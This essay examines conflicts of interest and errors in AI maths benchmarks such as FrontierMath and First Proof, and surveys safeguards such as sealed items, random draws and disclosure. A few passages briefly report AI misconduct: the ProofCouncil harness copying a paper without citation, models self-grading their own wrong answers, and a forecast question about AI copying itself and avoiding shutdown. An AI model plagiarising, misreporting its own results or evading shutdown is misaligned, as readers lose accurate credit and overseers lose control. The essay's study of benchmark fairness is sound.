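Epoch AI has since released a corrected version of FrontierMath, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it. But Epoch AI developed a newer benchmark of unsolved problems independently and is its only owner. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers, though only OpenAI has done so thus far.

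### Did OpenAI's access raise its scores?

OpenAI had many of the problems and their solutions before the announcement, so it could have trained o3 on them. There is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to, and it has denied using the problems to guide o3's development. A model that had memorised most of the answers would have scored much higher than 25%.

However, a company can benefit from access to the problems without training on them. It could test several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores highest, much as Meta could with its private variants on Chatbot Arena. The agreement that The Decoder describes covers only training.

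The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model. o3 solved about 45 of the 180 problems in OpenAI's test and about 29 of the 290 in Epoch AI's. If the larger set contains nearly all of the earlier problems, the added problems can't explain the drop, because the released model solved fewer in total. A weaker model or less computing power could explain it, so the drop isn't evidence of training on the answers.

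Comparing scores on accessible and held-out problems is more informative. The table combines the GPT-5.4 results with those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Set | Solved, accessible to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (either of two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
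| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI hadn't seen, than on the rest. An advantage from access would produce the opposite result. But all three models answered the same 48 problems, and the held-out ones may be easier, which could hide an advantage.

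On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI says the difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a large advantage is still possible. OpenAI also had the statements of the held-out problems in this set, so the comparison tests only whether having the solutions helped.

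Epoch AI could get a clearer answer by looking at models from other companies, which had access to none of these problems. If Claude and Gemini models also scored 30 points higher on the held-out part of Tier 4, the held-out problems would be easier for all the models, and OpenAI's access would seem to have made no difference. If they scored 45 points higher there and OpenAI's models only 30, access might be worth about 15 points.

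OpenAI may also have influenced which problems the mathematicians wrote. Epoch AI says that the company provided "technical expertise" as well as money, but doesn't say what that expertise involved. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose topics or rejected problems, and contributors who didn't know about its role couldn't have deliberately favoured its models. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that answers a program can check are also convenient for training models, but Epoch AI had its own reason to want such answers, which is that they are easier to mark.

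The held-out problems can't settle this, because they came from the same commission as the rest. If OpenAI had steered the whole set towards subjects its models were good at, those models would do well on both the held-out problems and the others. Detecting that would require comparing OpenAI's lead on FrontierMath with its lead on problems of similar difficulty that it didn't pay for.

Paying an evaluator doesn't guarantee a company a good result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and provided computing credits, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% on Tier 4.

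### Errors in the private problems

Errors in the problems probably affected scores more than OpenAI's access did. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it thought most of these errors were real. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338 of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but fewer people can then spot mistakes.

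Epoch AI had earlier found two errors while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. One was in the marking program, so Epoch regraded models' existing answers. The other was in a problem's wording, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only OpenAI's models gained from either correction. Each Tier 4 problem is worth about 2 points, so weaker models could have lost a little by not getting another try.

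### The first round of First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in longer proofs. The mathematicians had already answered each question in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. They first posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. None of them worked for an AI company during the project, and nobody funded it.

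AI models still had a small influence on the selection. Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 questions on Google's and OpenAI's models before choosing ten. They wanted questions that the models could understand and for which the models found no existing answer. The models didn't have to fail a question for it to be chosen, so this filter was much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Google kept the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, though the mathematicians had opted out of letting the companies train on them.

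Anyone could try the questions, using any method. OpenAI entered, as did Google DeepMind with its research agent Aletheia. OpenAI said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process was "not as clean" as a controlled evaluation. Its staff also sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, according to a statement quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

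If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, a mathematician who can recognise a correct proof can raise the success rate to 83% by choosing the best of five attempts.

Scientific American reported that some other entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models, although the rules didn't allow human mathematical input. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

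The organisers didn't enforce rules or mark the entries. Mathematicians discussed the entries in an online forum, and an answer counted as correct if people broadly agreed that it was. Aletheia's total of six out of ten, for example, is based on the majority opinion of the experts who assessed it. These results show that AI could help answer some of the questions, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies.

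### Running the tests and refereeing the proofs

For the next round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", university-built programs that call public models many times and check their work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

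Expert referees can still disagree about what counts as a solution. One problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who posed it had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to a well-known conjecture. The harness ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it proved the inequality for some larger probabilities and showed that it can fail for others. All three referees recommended only minor revisions, which counts as a pass. The pass seems right because the proofs were correct and partly new, but a referee who expected the original result could have failed the answer.

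Attribution was also difficult to grade. Three systems received passing grades on a geometry problem by adapting a paper by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem. ProofCouncil copied parts of the paper almost line by line without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a paper that did this. But the rules said that bad citations alone couldn't push a correct proof below "minor revisions", so ProofCouncil's proof passed.

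The organisers again tried candidate problems on AI models, this time with companies that promised not to retain the data. None of the models solved any of the final ten, though the organisers did not select problems for that reason. The tests led them to drop only two candidates, both because the answer followed easily from published work. One of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the base of Princeton's harness, Momus, but with only two problems removed, any own-vote penalty was probably small.

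First Proof also began accepting money from companies whose models it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations, which help pay for writing problems and refereeing solutions but not for the editors. Unlike OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, the donations didn't buy ownership of the problems or early access to them. The organisers disclosed the donations in the report on the results. The companies could still stop giving if they disliked those results, so the project isn't completely free of pressure.

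### Letting systems decline a problem

In October a third round introduced negative marks, so that systems would have a reason to give no answer when they were unsure. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and declining a problem scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a probability p of being right can expect:

expected score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A system should therefore answer only if it estimates that its chance of being correct is above 50%. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

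| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| OpenAI's entry | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof lets a system choose which of the ten problems to answer, but still scores it out of ten. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, for a score of 30%. It would have scored 60% if skipped problems didn't count, as on many forecasting sites.

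The three systems built mainly on GPT-6 Astra got nine, seven and four right, so the table compares harnesses as much as models. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and OpenAI's entry cost $36. Both got two more problems right than in June. Better models probably explain the gain, but the problems were new and some could have been easier. With only ten problems, the gain could also be luck.

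Few problems and expensive marking are the main disadvantages of First Proof's approach.

| | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | First Proof since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI | Foundations and other donors, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who sees the problems before the test | OpenAI | The organisers, authors and referees |
| Who runs the test | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for some of its own results | The organisers |
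| Who marks the answers | A program | About 30 experts |
| Number of problems | About 300 | 10 per round |
| Reusable | Yes | No |

A score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points on ten problems, compared with about 3 points on 290. First Proof is better evidence of whether AI can write an acceptable proof of something new. FrontierMath could be better for measuring small differences between models, but that precision is hard to use when one of the companies being evaluated owns the problems and so many of them contained errors.

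### Solved problems and missing failures

Companies also announce that their models have solved open problems, and they can choose which results to announce after seeing them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe these announcements as "a numerator without a denominator". A company whose model solves 10 of 20 problems can make the same announcement as one whose model solves 10 of 2,000.

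The proofs are valid either way. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. That shows AI can solve a famous problem, however many others the model may have failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call this and the solutions to two other well-known Erdős problems a watershed. The missing count of failures matters to anyone estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem, and at what cost.

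Some studies do report how many problems the models tried. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports results for Erdős's problems and for conjectures about integer sequences, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for a large set of results that OpenAI released in October. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers.

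| Problems | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Integer-sequence conjectures, Google DeepMind | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Open problems, OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372, including partial solutions | 9.3% |
| Selected Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Random recent conjectures, OpenAI's models | 200 | 125 proposed solutions | 62.5% |

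These rates aren't comparable, because the problems, models and definitions of success all differ. Google DeepMind's nine Erdős results also need interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom say the 353 items were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine solved statements came from seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved.

In another project, Google DeepMind screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in existing papers and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

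About 63% of OpenAI's 372 results were full solutions, so the company fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result would be about 11 times higher.

Jenne and colleagues found a much higher rate partly because many recent conjectures have had little attention. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a cost of only a few dollars per conjecture. No expert checked these answers. New instances of the same models reviewed them and accepted 84%, which would lower the rate to about 52%. The true rate may be lower still, because a model that marks its own work can repeat its mistakes, as Yuan and colleagues found with answer keys.

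Some of those solutions also relied on careless wording in the problems. One counterexample was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude. Finding such a gap is useful to them, but it doesn't answer the question they meant to ask.

FrontierMath Erdős was meant to be much harder. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each of five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so some failures may be due to trouble formalising an argument rather than finding one.

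Earlier AI successes had also removed problems from the list. For example, the unit distance conjecture couldn't be included because an OpenAI model had already solved it. Like a model-filtered benchmark, the list is therefore biased towards problems that AI has failed to solve, and the bias grows with each new solution. By late October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's latest release had solved many of the open problems Epoch tracks.

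## Safeguards that separate question authors from candidates

FrontierMath and First Proof both relied on outside mathematicians, but OpenAI still owned FrontierMath's problems and saw most of the answers. Organisers have several other ways to limit a candidate's influence, and a careful test needs more than one because each acts on a different part of the process.

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | Main cost |
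|---|---|---|
| Outside authors and sealed items | Writing and picking items | Experts' time, and items that are good for only one round |
| Random draw from a closed pool | Picking items | A pool much larger than the test |
| Equal contributions from opposing sides | None, but both sides get the same chance to write items | Recruiting and reviewing on both sides |
| Separate models for filtering and scoring | Filtering by a model's own answers | Many models, and scores on two different sets of items |
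| Exclusion rules fixed in advance | Dropping items after the results | Less freedom to deal with unexpected faults |
| Disclosure | None, but readers can allow for the influence | Little, though early disclosure can help candidates prepare |

### Outside authors and sealed items

In held-out authorship, people with no tie to any candidate write the questions, and no candidate sees them before the test. Independent funding prevents a company from steering the topics or threatening to withdraw its money. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from practising on them, or from releasing whichever version of a model does best on them. If the authors also don't know which models will take the test, they can't easily write questions that favour or disadvantage a particular model.

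These precautions don't control what happens after the authors submit their questions. An organiser could still try the questions on a candidate and keep only the ones it fails, or drop questions after a developer complains about a score.

Sealed questions also stop being secret the first time a model answers them on its developer's servers, unless the developer keeps no record. A cautious organiser therefore needs new questions for every round, which is expensive when experts have to write them. First Proof, for example, uses only ten problems at a time.

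Most of the evidence for having outsiders write the questions is indirect. Yuan and colleagues found that models do better on tests they have written themselves, and using outside authors should remove that advantage. But FrontierMath had too few held-out problems to show whether OpenAI gained from seeing the rest. An organiser could test this directly by giving a company's staff and outsiders the same list of topics, collecting the same number of questions from each group, and comparing the company's lead over its rivals on the two sets.

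### What outside authors can get wrong

Independent authors have favourite topics too. A professor of graph theory will probably write too many graph theory problems, and a model that is good at graph theory will then look better at mathematics than it is, even though the professor had no wish to help it. Organisers can limit this by setting the number of questions per topic before they hire authors, and by using several authors for each topic.

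Many authors also want to write questions that models get wrong, especially when the organisers pay for hard questions, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. These authors know the weaknesses of the models they use every day, so they may target a popular one even if nobody tells them which models will take the test. They may also prefer trick questions to ordinary ones that people need answered. The resulting score reflects what authors thought models couldn't do more than how useful the models are.

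Some outsiders know too little to write a valid question. A programmer who has never worked on a project, for example, may not realise that a test rejects a correct fix. Experts make mistakes too, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. A second expert can catch many errors by solving each question without seeing the answer, but that could easily double the cost.

### Random draws after the pool closes

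If candidates or their friends can propose items, an organiser can at least stop them from choosing which ones count. SMT-COMP, an annual contest between programs that work out whether complicated logical formulas can be true, has done this for years. One year's timetable shows the order of events:

1. On 12 April the organisers stopped accepting new problems.
2. By 31 May they had frozen the problem library and released the final versions of the competition's software.
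3. On 27 June entrants submitted the final versions of their programs.
4. On 30 June the organisers used the opening value of a New York stock index to set the seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices.

Nobody could know the seed until the problems and programs were final. An earlier competition took its seed from numbers supplied by the entrants. SMT-COMP's *Participants* page lists these numbers, which ranged from 42 to more than 1.5 billion, and the organisers added them up, excluding their own. A single entrant who picks a number at random makes the total unpredictable, but only if nobody sees the other numbers before choosing. An entrant who had seen them could try many numbers and submit the one that gave the best draw. Taking the seed from a stock index avoids this problem.

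On average, a candidate scores the same on a random draw of questions as on the whole pool, so the draw creates no selection effect. But any bias in the pool carries over to the test. If a candidate wrote 30% of the pool and does 20 points better on its own questions, it can expect to gain 0.30 × 20, or 6 points.

Quotas can limit how much contestants skew a test by submitting many problems. An early version of SMT-COMP drew 200 problems for each division and aimed for 170 from industry and 20 specially constructed ones. Someone who flooded the library with constructed problems could crowd out other people's, but could not increase that category's share of the test.

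The SMT-COMP problem library is public, so entrants can tune their programs to it. Under the SMT-COMP (2026) rules, problems therefore come from the previous year's library, which gives everyone a fair chance to study them. That makes sense for programs that must solve each formula afresh, but an AI model might memorise the answers. The rules also reduce the number of problems, because the 2025 contest took 9.98 years of processor time and left little room to check the results.

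### Equal contributions from opposing sides

Sometimes the only people who know a subject well enough to write questions have already taken sides. An organiser can then ask each side for the same number of questions, so that their advantages cancel out.

Suppose sides A and B each submit 50 items, and each side scores 80% on its own items and 60% on the other's. On A's items alone, A would lead by 20 points. If the organiser draws at random from all 100 items, half will come from each side on average, so each side can expect to score 70%.

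An unlucky draw can still favour one side. If the organiser draws 40 of the 100 items, usually between 15 and 25 will come from A. With 25 from A and 15 from B, A can expect to score 72.5% and B 67.5%. Drawing exactly 20 from each side prevents this.

The balance can also fail before the draw:

| What happens to A's items | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
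| Reviewers reject 25 of the 50 | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| They are 20 points harder for both sides | 60% | 60% |
| They are so hard that A scores 10% on them and B 4% | 35% | 42% |

Suppose A and B submit the same number of items, and reviewers reject half of A's and none of B's. Two thirds of the remaining pool then comes from B. Drawing equal numbers from each side restores the balance if A's remaining items are typical of what it submitted. But reviewers may have rejected the items that helped A most. In that case, if both sides score 70% on the remaining pool, an equal draw could give A 65% and B 75%. Reviewers should therefore not know who wrote each item, and the organiser should report how many of each side's items reviewers rejected.

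Harder items do no damage by themselves, as the third row shows. But when they are so hard that nearly everyone fails, A's lead on its own items shrinks from 20 points to 6, while B keeps its 20-point lead on the others. A side that tries too hard to stump its opponent can therefore put itself at a disadvantage. The figures in the last row follow the Rasch model, in which making an item harder divides everyone's odds of success by the same number. A's odds fall from 4:1 to 1:9, and B's from 3:2 to 1:24.

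Equal contributions are also fair only to the sides that contribute. An equally able newcomer, C, who wrote no items and scores 60%, would finish 10 points behind both A and B. With ten contributors, the gap would be only 2 points, which is one reason to combine tests by several authors. Not scoring authors on their own items, as in MathDuels, would remove C's disadvantage.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

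In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

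The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising for ten-minute forecasts, 33 in all. Four of these received about an hour's work from each forecaster. Both sides could propose questions, but the report describes no equal quota, and the staff made the final choice.

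That was reasonable for a project to explain a disagreement. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that the answers in 2030 may give early clues about which group forecasts AI better. The questions would then test the two groups, and it would matter whose questions the staff had picked.

The concerned group learned most from questions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. One question was whether alignment researchers would change their minds about the risk. For the median concerned participant, the answer would be worth 2.43% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, but for the median sceptic it would be worth nothing. An organiser who ranked questions by their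 value would get a very different test depending on which group they ranked them for.

An equal number of questions from each side wouldn't have made the test fair on its own, because the sides could also influence the answers. One question was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030, and a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide the answer. A panel with members from both sides, or a judge both had accepted beforehand, would be safer.

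The project took a lot of work for 33 questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Staff also moderated about 35 calls of an hour each. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

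Few participants changed their forecasts much, but that is weak evidence about whether the questions were fair, because two sides can agree that a test was fair and still disagree about what it means. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in these collaborations, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

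Requiring both sides to approve every item has a different drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that researchers may settle on experiments that every theory makes a prediction about but that aren't central to any of them. Letting each side add items to the pool without the other's approval avoids this, because each can submit the items it thinks matter most.

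### Filtering with some models and scoring others

Benchmark builders who want hard items can filter them with one group of models and score another. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, split models in half by owner (the person or organisation that released them). They used one group's answers to find items that favoured some model families over others of equal ability. They then dropped the half of the items with the largest differences, ranked the other group on the rest, and repeated the process with the groups swapped.

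Each model was scored on items chosen without its own answers or those of its owner's other models. Li points out that this design removes a model's own vote, and with it the own-vote penalty. It may not remove the penalty for related models, because many owners release modified versions of Llama, and one owner's version can help choose the items for another's. Nobody has measured how much of that penalty remains after such a split.

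The overall rankings hardly changed on the five benchmarks that Zheng and Yang tested. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. But on four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% for random selections of the same length and similar difficulty. On the fifth, the chosen items swapped no more pairs than random ones did.

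These results are a good reason not to give much weight to a lead of less than a point. The study examined how the mix of items affects close rankings, so it doesn't show that splitting the models makes a ranking more accurate. To test that safeguard, researchers could let one half of the models filter the items, score both halves on the remaining items, and measure how much worse the filtering half does than its scores on the whole pool would predict. They could then swap the halves and repeat the test.

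The split works best with many models. Zheng and Yang had 204 to 673 in each ranking, while a comparison of six leading companies would leave only three in each half. The halves also answer different items, so models in different halves can't be compared directly. Builders could link the two sets with some shared items and a Rasch model. Keeping each model family in one half would protect related models better but make the halves harder to balance.

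### Fixed rules for leaving items out

Before anyone sees a score, the organiser should say which faults disqualify a question, who decides, and how scores will be adjusted if a question is dropped. This makes it harder for candidates to argue for dropping the questions they failed.

SMT-COMP excluded problems whose correct answer nobody had established. It also excluded problems that every program from the previous year had solved within five seconds, unless this would leave too few. The second rule uses the candidates' own answers, but it affects the results much less than a majority vote would. Each of those programs loses the same number of correct answers, so their order on the previous year's results can't change. A new program could still benefit if it would have failed one of the excluded problems.

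In May 2016, a month before that year's contest, someone asked whether problems without established answers would really be left out. Weber (2016), in *SMT-COMP 2016*, replied for the organisers that the rules were clear and that it wouldn't be appropriate to change them at short notice. The organisers might run the programs on those problems afterwards and report the results separately. This seems the best way to handle a strict rule, because the excluded problems may include some of the hardest and most interesting.

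If some items have no result, the organiser can report a range. Suppose a candidate answers k of n scored items correctly and the organiser leaves out m others. Its score on all the items must then be in this range:

k / (n + m) ≤ score on all items ≤ (k + m) / (n + m)

If a candidate answers 70 of 90 items correctly and another 10 items are left out, its published score is 77.8%, but its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. It could therefore be better or worse than a rival that scored 74% on all 100, but it is behind one that scored 82%.

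Counting omitted items as failures gives the bottom of the range, 70%, and removes any reason for a candidate to skip items it expects to fail. This rule is right when the candidate declined to answer or its own software crashed, but too harsh when the organiser's equipment failed. In that case, reporting the range is more honest. If an item is faulty, the organiser should remove it for everyone and publish the scores with and without it.

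No list of rules will cover every fault. When an organiser finds one that the rules don't cover, they should at least check for it in the items that candidates passed, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

### Disclosure

Organisers should also disclose who wrote, screened and paid for the items. Readers then know where to look for bias, although disclosure doesn't change the scores. When FrontierMath came out, for example, readers couldn't take OpenAI's role into account because they didn't know about it.

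For benchmarks that models have filtered, Li recommends naming the models that voted and their model lines, and stating the voting rule and how it treats ties. If four of eight models solve an item, for example, a rule that keeps items solved by "fewer than half" removes it, while one that keeps items solved by "no more than half" doesn't. The builders should also keep each model's result on each item, report the voting models' results separately from those of other models, and say whether the scored answers were the ones used in the vote.

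Incomplete documentation seems to be common. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, and five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. Publishing most of this information has almost no downside, but an organiser may want to withhold the question authors' names until after the test, because a developer could use those authors' earlier work to guess the topics.

### What the law requires of outside auditors

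The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York also regulate these developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Third-party audits are more established in the regulation of online content, and the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois rule with those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

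Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must know the subject and, in its report, name the people involved, explain its methods and disclose any conflicts of interest.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

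These rules give auditors more independence than outside testers who need a company's invitation. But the company still chooses its auditor, so a firm that writes a harsh report could lose the next year's contract. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors or requiring companies to keep them for several years.

The Act also does not specify who writes the items in a safety test. The auditor checks whether a company has published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when the company releases a model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently write, choose and mark every item itself and still pass the audit, as long as it followed its framework and described its tests honestly.
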